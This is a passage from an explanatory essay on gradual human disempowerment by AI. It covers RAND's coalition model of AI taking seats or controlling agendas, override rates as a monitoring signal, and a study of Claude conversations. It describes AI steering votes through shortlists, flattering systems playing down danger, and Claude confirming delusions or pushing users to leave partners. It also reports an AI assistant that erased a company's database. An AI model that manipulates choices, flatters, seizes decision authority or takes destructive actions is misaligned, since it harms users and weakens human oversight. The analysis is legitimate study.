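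Cheap, mediocre AI could therefore take a large share of people's wages, but courts and armies would be much harder for it to take over. If control depends most on officials who could refuse an order, AI's accuracy and reliability matter most in the later, more dangerous steps. Greater accuracy would then raise the risk of disempowerment, even as it reduced the ordinary harm from wrong decisions.

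### How far it has gone

By October 2026, AI had not displaced human work on anywhere near the scale the argument requires. The signs already described, such as falling employment among some young workers and reduced police hiring in China, are limited to particular groups. Kulveit and colleagues use American figures from 2024 for labour's share and consumer spending, which show an economy that still depends heavily on human workers and shoppers.

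This is reassuring about the present, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. The paper predicts that disempowerment could begin slowly and that wages could rise before they fall, so several good years would fit both its scenario and a much happier one. That makes the forecast hard to refute in the short run. This isn't a reason to reject it, but people should be cautious about treating each new AI product as confirmation.

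Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely read or watched material comes from AI, and for the state, how complex new laws are and how much elections still influence policy. The most useful evidence would come from a country where labour's share of the economy fell sharply. If its government continued to respond to voters as well as before, that would be strong evidence against the third claim. If voters lost influence as wages shrank, and countries that hadn't automated saw no such change, that would strongly support the claim.

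## Whether people, institutions or loyal AI systems would stop it

If AI took over most paid work, a government could tax the companies that profited and share out the money. If those companies then tried to buy political influence, voters could elect someone to restrain them. Societies often use one institution to correct another, so a loss of human influence over the economy needn't spread to other institutions.

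Kulveit and colleagues expect such corrections to be weaker than they look, because the economy, culture and the state can each damage the other two. Rich companies pay for election campaigns and own newspapers, governments set the rules for companies and the press, and culture affects what voters think they can demand. When one institution makes up for another's failure, people also come to rely on it more. If AI is also weakening their influence over that institution, the rescue gains them time but makes the next failure more serious.

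### Living on a tax

Redistribution is the paper's example of a shifted burden. In the earlier illustration, a 50% tax on capital income restored most household spending after wages had disappeared. With the same figures, this is what happens if a later government lowers the rate:

| Tax rate | Spending by recipients | Spending by owners | All household spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 20 | 65 |
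| 20% | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The recipients now live on payments set by a single number, which Parliament could cut for everybody in one vote. They couldn't strike in response, because nobody needs their work. By contrast, a worker with a bad employer can look for another one, and no single decision could stop every employer from paying wages.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The dividend has still survived, partly because politicians know how popular it is. A government could also give people shares in AI companies instead of payments. People would then depend less on each year's budget, but they would still depend on courts to protect their shares.

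Shifting a burden to another institution makes sense if that institution is stronger than the one that dropped it. Pensioners have long relied on the state, which is an encouraging precedent. So the example shows that redistribution can't be the whole answer, but not that it would fail. Whether it would fail depends on whether citizens can still use elections to control a state that no longer needs their work, which is the disputed part of the argument.

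### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one larger, and leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. People have fought back before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s.

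Jedlička can imagine a similar conflict over AI. People whose jobs and profits depend on it would be on one side, perhaps joined by people who have become attached to AI companions. In a study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. People who have lost work or independence would be on the other side. He expects some people to react to AI with what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat.

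Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. The disempowerment paper discusses a government that taxes AI companies to support displaced workers, which is a case of negative feedback. It also briefly considers revolt, and assumes that AI-run security forces would contain it. But he is right that the paper pays far more attention to how the harm would grow than to who would resist it.

The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent for Jedlička because they mostly lost. Parliament made breaking textile machinery punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. These human soldiers could have refused, but on the whole they obeyed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it tried to overturn.

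Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026 has been limited. Protesters have gone on hunger strike to demand a halt to work on the most advanced systems, and activists have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting the data that developers collect. Neither tactic has stopped that work. Some American towns have turned down data centres, but developers can apply elsewhere. The training pauses of 2026 were a response to misbehaving AI agents, and people may react differently to systems that work well.

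Jedlička's best example is the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which won several rules on AI, including one that prevents studios from making writers use it. The writers won because studios needed scripts, and that kind of leverage disappears once AI can write the scripts.

This suggests that timing matters a lot. Suppose the force of a protest depends on the share of workers whom AI has displaced, multiplied by the share whom employers still need. When AI has displaced 10% of workers, the result is 0.09, because few people are angry. At 50%, it is 0.25. At 90%, it is 0.09 again, because most people are angry but hardly any can hurt an employer by striking. The real relationship is surely messier, and displaced workers' votes would still count. Jedlička points out that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier displaced workers did. But this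 is most encouraging if they act early.

### Alarm and resignation

People's reactions also depend on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks forecasts of very powerful AI could have the reverse effect, alarming people enough that they prevent what was forecast. He calls the point at which people's response to the AI they expect is strong enough to redirect its development a "social singularity". It could come long before such AI is built, or instead of it.

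Resignation seems at least as plausible. An OpenAI employee's essay, written in a personal capacity and adapted from an autumn 2026 Harvard lecture, describes a "silent consensus" that people will inevitably lose their leading role in the world. Not everyone who expects this welcomes it, but they struggle to imagine an alternative. In the happy version, people are like passengers in a very nice car who can't control where it goes, and any work they do is mostly a game.

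The essayist rejects both the consensus and the comforting reply that AI is only a tool without real understanding, since that reply may not hold as AI improves. The essayist instead argues for human control from the past, on the grounds that people created morality, law and art, and that a person doesn't lose her standing as a citizen because her neighbour has better judgment.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the most accurate decision-maker is automatically entitled to decide. It is less useful to a company whose managers are slower than a rival's software. Still, if people are handing over control partly because they think they have no choice, convincing them that they have one could change the outcome.

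### Advisers that tell the truth

Some people who study AI risk expect AI to help. Suppose developers learn to build loyal systems, which give their users truthful advice and serve their interests as the users understand them. A shareholder could ask her system whether the company's plans would leave her powerless in 20 years. If the answer was yes, she could vote against the plans and ask the system to help her persuade other shareholders.

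*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They don't want to lose that control, truthful advisers would warn them well in advance, and they are few enough to negotiate with one another. The essay's rough guess is that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite loyal AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

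The obvious reply is that competition would make people ignore the warnings. In a contest between two teams of people and AI, Team A's owners might tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while Team B's owners do the same but add that people must stay in charge. Team A seems bound to win and to end up without human control.

But if Team A's AI is loyal, it will win and then do what its owners want. An investor can leave a fund manager alone for ten years and still own the money. In the same way, an owner can let AI run her company unsupervised and keep the profits and the right to replace the AI. Competition gives her a reason to stop making decisions, but no obvious reason to give up ownership.

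She has more to fear if she can't be sure that the AI is loyal. Suppose an honest system offers to build a faster successor and reports a 90% chance that the successor will be loyal too. She accepts because she thinks her rival would. If she accepts the same offer ten times, and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten successors are loyal is about 35%. At 99% each time, it would be about 90%. Even accurate warnings don't protect her if she thinks refusing would be worse.

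*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that rivals can agree not to take such risks, because they meet again and again and can punish anyone who cheats. Suppose two powers each gain 3 a year if both keep people in charge, and 2 if neither does. If only one drops human control, it gains 5 that year, after which the other drops it too and both get 2. If $\delta$ is the chance that the rivalry continues for another year, keeping the agreement pays when

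$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \geq\ 5+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds if $\delta$ is at least two-thirds. The agreement is therefore stable as long as both expect the rivalry to last. If a one-year lead might let the winner dominate for good, there may be no later round in which to punish it. Loyal advisers could help each side detect cheating, but they couldn't remove the reward for it.

An ordinary citizen, by contrast, might have one fairly weak AI system to represent her, while the government has tens of thousands of better ones. If nobody needs her work, even an excellent system might have little to suggest. It could help her vote, sue or organise more effectively, but it couldn't give her anything new to bargain with. If its developer had trained it to obey the law, it might also refuse to help with illegal protest, which has sometimes changed unjust laws.

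People may not want AI that tells them the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario that counts against its own position, in which about 20 leading companies compete for customers who increasingly dislike warnings that humanity is losing control. The companies sell AI that flatters these customers and plays down the danger. The systems get better at anything a user can check but remain misleading about the long-term future. Truthful AI is still on sale, but the people who want it are a shrinking minority, partly because they start fewer AI companies.

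Accuracy does harm in this scenario because it leads a user to trust the adviser more than she should. She can test its answers about tax or train times, but not its forecast of who will hold power in 20 years. The harm still depends on error, because the forecast is misleading. A truthful adviser wouldn't cause it, but would face a harder problem if its user preferred a quiet life to a political fight. It could respect that preference and leave her alone, or steer her by pressing her to care.

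The loyal-AI objection is a fairly good reason to doubt that everyone, including rulers, would lose control. It is less reassuring for everyone but the rulers, because the people with the best advisers would also have the most power to protect. The remaining danger is therefore closer to the worry about powerful owners.

### A slow decline with a sudden end

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond, because people would understand the problem better as it developed and would have more capable AI to help them. But a slow process can end suddenly, which would cut that time short.

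In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as an abrupt AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it breaks under a shock it would once have survived. She calls her scenario "Perfect Storm MISTER". Jedlička lists the harms behind the acronym as manipulation, insecurity (including cyberattacks and biological threats), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights.

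A simple model, which isn't hers, shows how such harms could add up. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 5 units, and the chance of a shock larger than $x$ in any year is $e^{-x}$. Its chance of collapse is then 0.7% a year. One harm that lowers the limit from 5 to 4.6 raises this to 1.0%, which few people would notice. Five such harms lower the limit to 3 and raise the chance to 5% a year, or about 40% over ten years. The collapse could surprise everyone, because none of the five harms looked serious.

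Kasirzadeh's model relies heavily on errors and attacks. In it, criminals use AI to break into computer networks, manipulative assistants mislead their users, and people's rights are violated. More reliable systems and better security would reduce many of these harms, so the accident model and ordinary policing are still very useful here. Gradual disempowerment can happen without an attack or a final shock, even if every system does what its owner asked.

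The two accounts overlap on surveillance and job losses, which accurate systems can also cause. They could reinforce each other, because a society in which few people can run anything without AI would probably survive fewer shocks. But everyone would notice a collapse, whereas a disempowered society could be orderly and prosperous, with no single event to make people demand a change.

### What would make the loss permanent

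Gradual disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if people can't undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the process into three steps: people transfer important authority to AI, become less able to act for themselves, and then lose every realistic way of regaining that ability. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is evidence only of the first, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

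A country whose tax office runs on AI could return the work to people if it had the legal right, trained staff, and enough money to keep going during the change. If training took five years and the treasury could last only one year without revenue, the country couldn't switch the system off immediately, but it could leave it running while it trained people. Dependence alone therefore slows reversal without preventing it. Reversal could still be blocked if a ruler forbade the training, a rival country took advantage of the expense, or voters never saw a reason to pay for it, especially if every tax bill was correct.

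Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that ordinary budgeting could have this effect. Governments would keep spending on visible crises and lose the analysts who plan for slower ones. Once their expertise fell below some threshold, rebuilding it would cost more than they were willing to pay. Meanwhile, AI systems would go on applying the values of the people who first set them up. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delay that point to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

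Those figures come from a model, not from observing institutions, and they depend heavily on whether anyone keeps rebuilding lost capacity. Suppose a government's capacity starts at 100, decays continuously at 6% a year, and can't recover once it falls to 30. It reaches that point in about 20 years. Safeguards that slow the decay to 4% extend this to about 30 years, much as in Sahoo's results. But if the government has those safeguards and also trains enough people to add 2 units a year, its capacity levels off at 50 and never reaches 30. Sahoo thinks institutions won't normally make this investment, and proposes a constitutionally protected budget to require it.

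The loss would also have to be nearly worldwide. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one large country kept courts and ministries that people could run, others could copy it or hire its experts. If five regions each had an independent 50% chance of losing control for good, the chance that all five would lose it would be about 3%. Competition would push them in the same direction, so the real chance would be higher, but a permanent loss everywhere would still require much more than a permanent loss in one country.

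### Four remedies and their weak points

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening people's control, and studying how to align whole societies.

Measurement could show whether people were losing influence, and RAND, an American research institute, has suggested some measures, but it is hard to decide what to count. Suppose officials sign all 10,000 of an AI system's recommendations in a month, after changing three. People make 100% of the decisions if signatures are counted, but affect only 0.03% if changes are counted. If the system was right in the other 9,997 cases, three is the correct number of changes. Neither figure shows whether the officials could have stopped a decision they found indecent. A ministry would learn more by having the officials run the service without AI for a week each year.

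Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that someone also has to act on the measurements. She recommends "strategic friction", which means designing work so that a person has to step in at certain points. This would keep people in practice and draw their attention to important choices. However, like the recruiters, they would have less reason to concentrate as the AI improved, and stepping in could become a formality.

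Friction also costs money. In an example from the same article, a hammer factory that wants to keep its staff faces a competitor with robots. A law requiring both factories to employ people would still leave imported hammers cheaper, unless the government taxed imports or applied the same rule to foreign factories.

A progressive tax on AI revenue would slow the replacement of workers and help pay for redistribution. It would also give the government a financial interest in AI's growth. If AI taxes supplied 60% of public revenue, a rule that cut AI companies' taxable income by a tenth would cost the government about 6% of its revenue, so ministers might be reluctant to pass it.

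Better democratic processes, and AI that people can understand, would make it easier for voters to notice a problem and object. But voters form their opinions partly from media that AI may increasingly produce, and they need officials to carry out their decisions. Reform is therefore likely to work best while people still do the work of media and government. For example, human judges could enforce a constitutional limit that passed early, at least at first.

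The paper also suggests AI delegates, which would represent people's interests in dealings that are too fast or complicated for them to follow. But a government that provided the delegates could order them to put the law before their users' interests and then change the law, and if companies provided them, poorer people might get worse ones. Competition among providers would help, although most users would have trouble judging whether a delegate was loyal or just persuasive.

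Research on aligning whole societies does not yet offer much of a remedy, because nobody has described in any detail what a well-aligned society of people and AI would look like. Writing a precise description might also raise the same problem as Sledge's directive, since it would mean deciding for everybody how much protection or freedom each person should have.

A narrower limit might avoid some of these difficulties. If control depends most on people who could refuse an order, a country could automate its factories but still require human judges, police officers, soldiers and senior officials. Suppose their pay comes to 8% of the economy today. If the economy grew tenfold and their pay doubled, the same number of people would cost only 1.6% of it. The country could easily afford them, but keeping them involved would be harder. An army whose soldiers approve every shot might lose to one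 that fires without asking, and a judge who has spent 20 years signing whatever the software drafts may not refuse when it matters.

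## RAND's model of who decides

A judge who signs whatever the software drafts still has the formal power to decide each case. Whether she has lost control depends on what it means to decide something. Alvin Moon, a mathematician at RAND, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher there, try to make that precise in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision.

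The model is about collective human agency, which Boudreaux describes in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), as how people make decisions together. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece in The Washington Stand, a Christian advocacy group's news site, paraphrases the report's fuller definition as humanity's capacity to make important choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. A town may lose some of this capacity if it lets software set its budget, but not if a resident lets an app pick her lunch.

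The worry is a few years older than RAND's model. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) claimed that even AI that does what people intend can wear down their agency, and called for research on the problem.

### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is any set of members of a group. It is decisive between two options if the group always picks whichever one all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A coalition that is decisive between every pair of options gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

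Suppose a town has a planning committee of five people who decide by majority vote. Any group of three or more can get its way, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because any larger group could lose a member and still have a majority. Each member belongs to six of these ten, so everyone has some power but nobody is indispensable.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If the town gave the committee's chair a veto, the smallest group able to pass a proposal would still have three members, but there would be only six such groups, and the chair would be in all of them.

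### Removing people

AI can reduce human agency by leaving fewer people in decision-making roles, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. If the town bought planning software and cut the committee to three people, there would be three minimal coalitions of two. If it cut the committee to one person, she would decide everything. Most of the members would lose power in either case, but humans would still make every decision because the software has no vote.

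Perhaps more often, software takes over a whole class of cases. Suppose it decides 900 of the committee's 1,000 applications a year. The committee keeps its ten minimal coalitions for the other 100, so anyone who looked only at its meetings would see no change. Counting applications would suggest that people had lost 90% of their control, but that may overstate the loss if the 900 are for garden sheds and the 100 are for housing estates. A useful measure must therefore account for how much each decision matters.

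### Giving AI a vote

AI enfranchisement is the report's term for AI systems becoming members of the deciding group. Suppose the committee gives some of its five seats to a single AI system that always casts all its votes the same way. The system then counts as one member.

| Seats held by the AI | Minimal coalitions | Those with only humans | Members in the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
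| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two seats, the AI loses only if all three remaining people vote against it. If each of them voted by tossing a coin, the AI's votes would determine the result 75% of the time and each person's vote 25% of the time. With three seats, the AI decides the result however the other two people vote.

When the AI takes its first seat, the total number of coalitions stays at ten, but the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four. Someone who counted only the total would miss the largest single loss of human influence in the table.

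The result also depends on treating the AI as one member. If the town instead bought three systems from three companies, each with its own seat, there would still be ten minimal coalitions. But if the companies had trained their systems on much the same data, the three might nearly always vote together, and the two humans would be about as powerless as before. No one could tell this from the membership list, so someone would have to study how the systems vote.

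The list also doesn't show whose wishes the AI carries out. If the mayor can tell the system how to vote, its three seats make the mayor a dictator, and a human still decides. If the system votes for whatever most residents want, power has moved from five committee members to the whole town. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to this more hopeful case. It treats an AI system as a rule that turns many people's preferences into a decision, so that we can test whether the rule is fair. To judge how much human agency remains, we therefore need to know who can instruct the AI as well as how many seats it holds.

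### Choosing the options

AI can also gain power without a vote, by choosing which options people see. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Boudreaux considers it the most subtle way AI could erode agency, because people wouldn't know about the options it left out.

Suppose all five people keep their seats, but an AI cuts ten possible sites for a new school to two before they vote. The vote itself still has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. But if the AI has each member's ranking of the sites, it can make any one of at least nine sites win by pairing it with a site that a majority likes less. With five voters and no ties, this fails only for a site that would lose to every other site, and there can be at most one of those.

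The AI needs accurate information about the members to do this. Suppose a majority would rank the sites consistently from one to ten, and the AI is trying to get the ninth chosen. The ninth can beat only the tenth, so if the AI picks the other site on the shortlist at random, it has a one in nine chance of success. If it has the ranking, it can pick the tenth and succeed every time.

The same knowledge would make an honest AI more useful. A random shortlist of two of the ten sites would include the committee's favourite only 20% of the time. An honest AI that knew the members' rankings would always include it, so the committee would make the same choice as if it had seen all ten. Greater accuracy therefore makes agenda control more helpful or more dangerous depending on what the AI is trying to do, and the members would see two sensible-looking sites in both cases.

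An AI that cannot remove an option can sometimes still steer the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose two committee members rank three sites A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If the committee votes on two sites and then puts the winner against the third, the third site always wins. Majority voting has long been known to have this weakness. Around 1950, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some mild-looking conditions, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Majority rule avoids a dictator, but it sometimes produces cyclical preferences that whoever sets the agenda can exploit.

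A count of coalitions can still measure agenda control if it covers the whole process and not just the final vote. To be sure of getting a particular site, three members now need the AI to put it on the list. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of three members and the AI. This count still understates the AI's power because it ignores the AI's ability to exploit the votes of people who would have preferred something else.

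The committee could protect itself by letting any three members add a site to the list. That would work well with ten sites, because the members could read about all of them, but a similar rule would work badly for an employer who uses AI because nobody has time to read 10,000 job applications. The employer could still audit a random sample of the rejections.

### A single coalition that decides everything

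Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the example, the committee reaches this state when the AI takes its third seat. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies similar mathematics to combining the beliefs of several agents, calls the only member of a one-member decisive coalition a "dictator".

But a single minimal coalition doesn't have to be a dictator. If a jury of twelve must be unanimous, the only coalition that can reach a verdict is all twelve jurors. The jury fits the description of the end state, yet every juror has a veto. The number of coalitions is therefore alarming only alongside the other measures, which would show that the jury's coalition is large and entirely human.

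Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons people might never get their power back from AI. The AI systems would be in control, so they would have to agree to give it up. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly and complicated.

The coalition structure establishes only that the AI's agreement is needed, and that depends heavily on the word "all". An AI with three seats decides every planning application, but if the town council appoints the committee, the council can take the seats away next week. The loss would be permanent only if the AI also controlled who gets a vote in the council and in any body above it. Even then, an obedient AI would hand power back if people asked.

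Lost skills and high costs can occur without the end state. A town could keep five people on its committee, with all ten coalitions, and have nobody left who can read a flood map without software. The point of no return might therefore come well before the coalition count reaches one, or it might never come. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this difficulty by using separate quantities for how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep or recover it. Moon and Boudreaux mostly measure current influence, and address recovery in a separate recommendation that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making and that they keep the expertise to do it.

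The model also doesn't easily cover cases where people lose power and nobody gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose AI makes planning applications so easy to write that the committee receives 20,000 a year instead of 1,000, and by law any application it hasn't considered within eight weeks is approved automatically. All five members keep their votes and no software has one, but most of the town's new buildings go up without anyone deciding on them.

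### Accuracy as a reason to give up seats

None of the three measures depends on how often the AI is right. An AI with three seats decides everything, whether it is nearly always correct or no more accurate than a coin flip. Most accidents don't affect the measures either. The Washington Stand's article opens with an AI assistant that erased a small company's customer database and backups in nine seconds. That was a serious failure, but it gave the assistant no lasting authority over the company, and the data was eventually recovered.

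Accuracy matters to the argument as a reason for people to delegate. Boudreaux says that each decision to hand something over to AI might make perfect sense, even though thousands or millions of them could leave no human really deciding anything. The committee shows how this could happen. Suppose it decides questions of fact, such as whether a site will flood, and each person is right 70% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, the committee's decisions are correct this often:

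| The AI is right | No AI seats | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 83.7% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 90% of the time | 83.7% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| 99% of the time | 83.7% | 91.4% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

A committee that cared only about accuracy would give the AI one seat once it was more accurate than a person, a second seat once its accuracy passed about 84%, and the decisive third seat above about 93%. At 90%, the committee still does best by keeping three people who can outvote the AI, because they are usually right when all three disagree with it. At 99%, keeping that power leads to 23 extra wrong decisions in every 1,000.

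This indicates how many avoidable mistakes could result from another of Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations, that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Twenty-three avoidable mistakes might be acceptable if they let a planning committee keep the power to overrule its software, but they would be much harder to defend if the decisions were medical diagnoses.

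The wording of such a minimum would also matter. A rule that every decisive coalition must contain at least one human would allow the AI to hold two seats, since it would still need one person's support. But if each of the three people independently had an even chance of going along with a bad recommendation, the AI would get the vote it needed 87.5% of the time. A rule that people must always be able to outvote the AI would be stronger, but it would also depend on them paying attention.

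The table applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether the town should build a school or a park depends on what its residents value, so an AI can't be 99% accurate about it in the same sense. It could predict very well what residents would say, but they might reasonably want to argue about the choice and change their minds. The case for giving up seats is much weaker on such questions, though a committee used to following the AI on floods may not notice the difference.

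### What a low override rate means

Applying the model to a real institution means finding out which coalitions are decisive in practice. Formal rules are a poor guide, because a form may still carry a human signature long after software has started making the decision. A decisive coalition would get its way even if others disagreed, so the best evidence comes from actual disagreements. People rarely disagree with an accurate AI, so as the system becomes more accurate, it becomes harder to tell whether they could still overrule it.

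Boudreaux suggests more practical signs, including how often people override the AI's recommendations. Any office that records both the recommendation and the final decision can measure this, but the result is ambiguous. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $d$ is the share of errors that reviewers catch and $f$ is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject, the override rate is

$$o = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

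Suppose two benefit offices both have an $f$ of 0.1%. In the first, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. In the second, it is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch 9% of its errors. Both offices have an override rate of about 1.9%, but out of 10,000 decisions, the first lets 20 of the AI's errors through and the second lets 1,820 through.

A low override rate can therefore mean that the system is good or that people have stopped checking it. Boudreaux puts more weight on trends than on any single figure, but a trend helps only if someone also measures the AI's error rate. If overrides fall from 10% to 1% and errors fall just as fast, the reviewers may be as alert as before, but if errors stay at 10%, they have probably stopped checking.

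An office could measure alertness more directly by planting mistakes. Airports do this when they add images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures screeners examine. Of 200 planted errors, reviewers in the good office would catch about 180 and those in the bad one about 18. The office would have to remove the planted cases before they affected anyone, and reviewers might become unusually careful if they knew they were being tested.

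A reviewer who catches every planted error may still have no authority to refuse a decision that is correct but cruel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that meaningful agency requires people to be able, through their institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works, but not to supervise every action. By that standard, an office could be under human control without any overrides, provided that someone can change its rules and has the staff to carry out the change. Frequent overrides might not amount to control if officials are only correcting spelling mistakes in decisions they can't alter.

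The time people have to decide is easy to measure, but it is useful mainly as a warning. An official who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can't be reviewing it properly, even if the procedure requires her to. Giving her ten minutes would make proper review possible but wouldn't prove that she reads the file.

Boudreaux also proposes looking at the scope of an AI's authority, such as whether it handles one task or many. Of his three signs, this is the closest to pervasive control, and it doesn't become ambiguous as the AI gets more accurate. An institution can usually list what its software has permission to do. Comparing those lists is harder, because a system that only decides who gets parole has fewer tasks than one that books meeting rooms, orders paper and sorts post, but more power over people's lives. An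 auditor would do better to record how many people each decision affects, how much it affects them and whether they can go elsewhere.

In June 2026, Boudreaux told RAND that work was under way on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Auditors couldn't do this by testing the model alone, because the same model could draft minutes for one planning committee, choose the shortlist for another and hold three seats on a third.

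## A study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude

An auditor can usually find out who decided what in a planning committee by reading its minutes. Personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no minutes, but when someone asks a chatbot for advice, the company that runs it has a record of the conversation. In January 2026, four researchers published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of such records. It examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, to estimate how often AI advice might displace people's own judgment.

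None of the four is neutral, since two were working for Anthropic and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. *Who's in Charge?* later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but outsiders can't check its ratings against the conversations.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot convinces her that the forest is only scrubland, it has distorted her beliefs. If it pressures her into ranking economic growth above wildlife when she doesn't hold that view, the value judgment isn't her own. If she is short of time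 and submits a comment it drafted that misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values.

"Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his position and acts on his own values.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. The researchers compare this to seeing a doctor. A patient depends on the doctor for both the diagnosis and the prescription, which creates a risk even if the doctor is excellent.

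The researchers rate each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating depends on what Claude does, and it is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. For values and actions, the rating depends mainly on how much the user delegates to Claude. Someone who lets Claude make many decisions in several areas of her life gets a severe rating for actions, whether the decisions are good or bad.

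### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample is a random selection of consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation for the three risks and for four conditions that might make them worse, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Claude wrote descriptions of what had happened in the conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of these groups instead of the conversations themselves.

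To test Claude's ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Claude gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who always answered "mild" on the four-level scale would be within one level of everything except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure rare mistakes, which can greatly distort the count of something rare. Claude rated about 1,140 conversations as a severe risk to beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations, those mistakes would account for about 1,100 of them. The first filter also missed cases. In a separate test, it threw out about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture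 and not precise rates, which seems right.

### How often, and about what

Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs at the rate found in the study. That figure counts conversations that carry a risk, not people harmed, and one person may have several of them. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

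The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least a moderate rating for one of the three forms, although Anthropic's summary gives a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

In the worst cases involving beliefs, users said that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In those involving values, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In those involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for the user to send, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours first. The user would send the message, come back with the reply, and ask what to say next.

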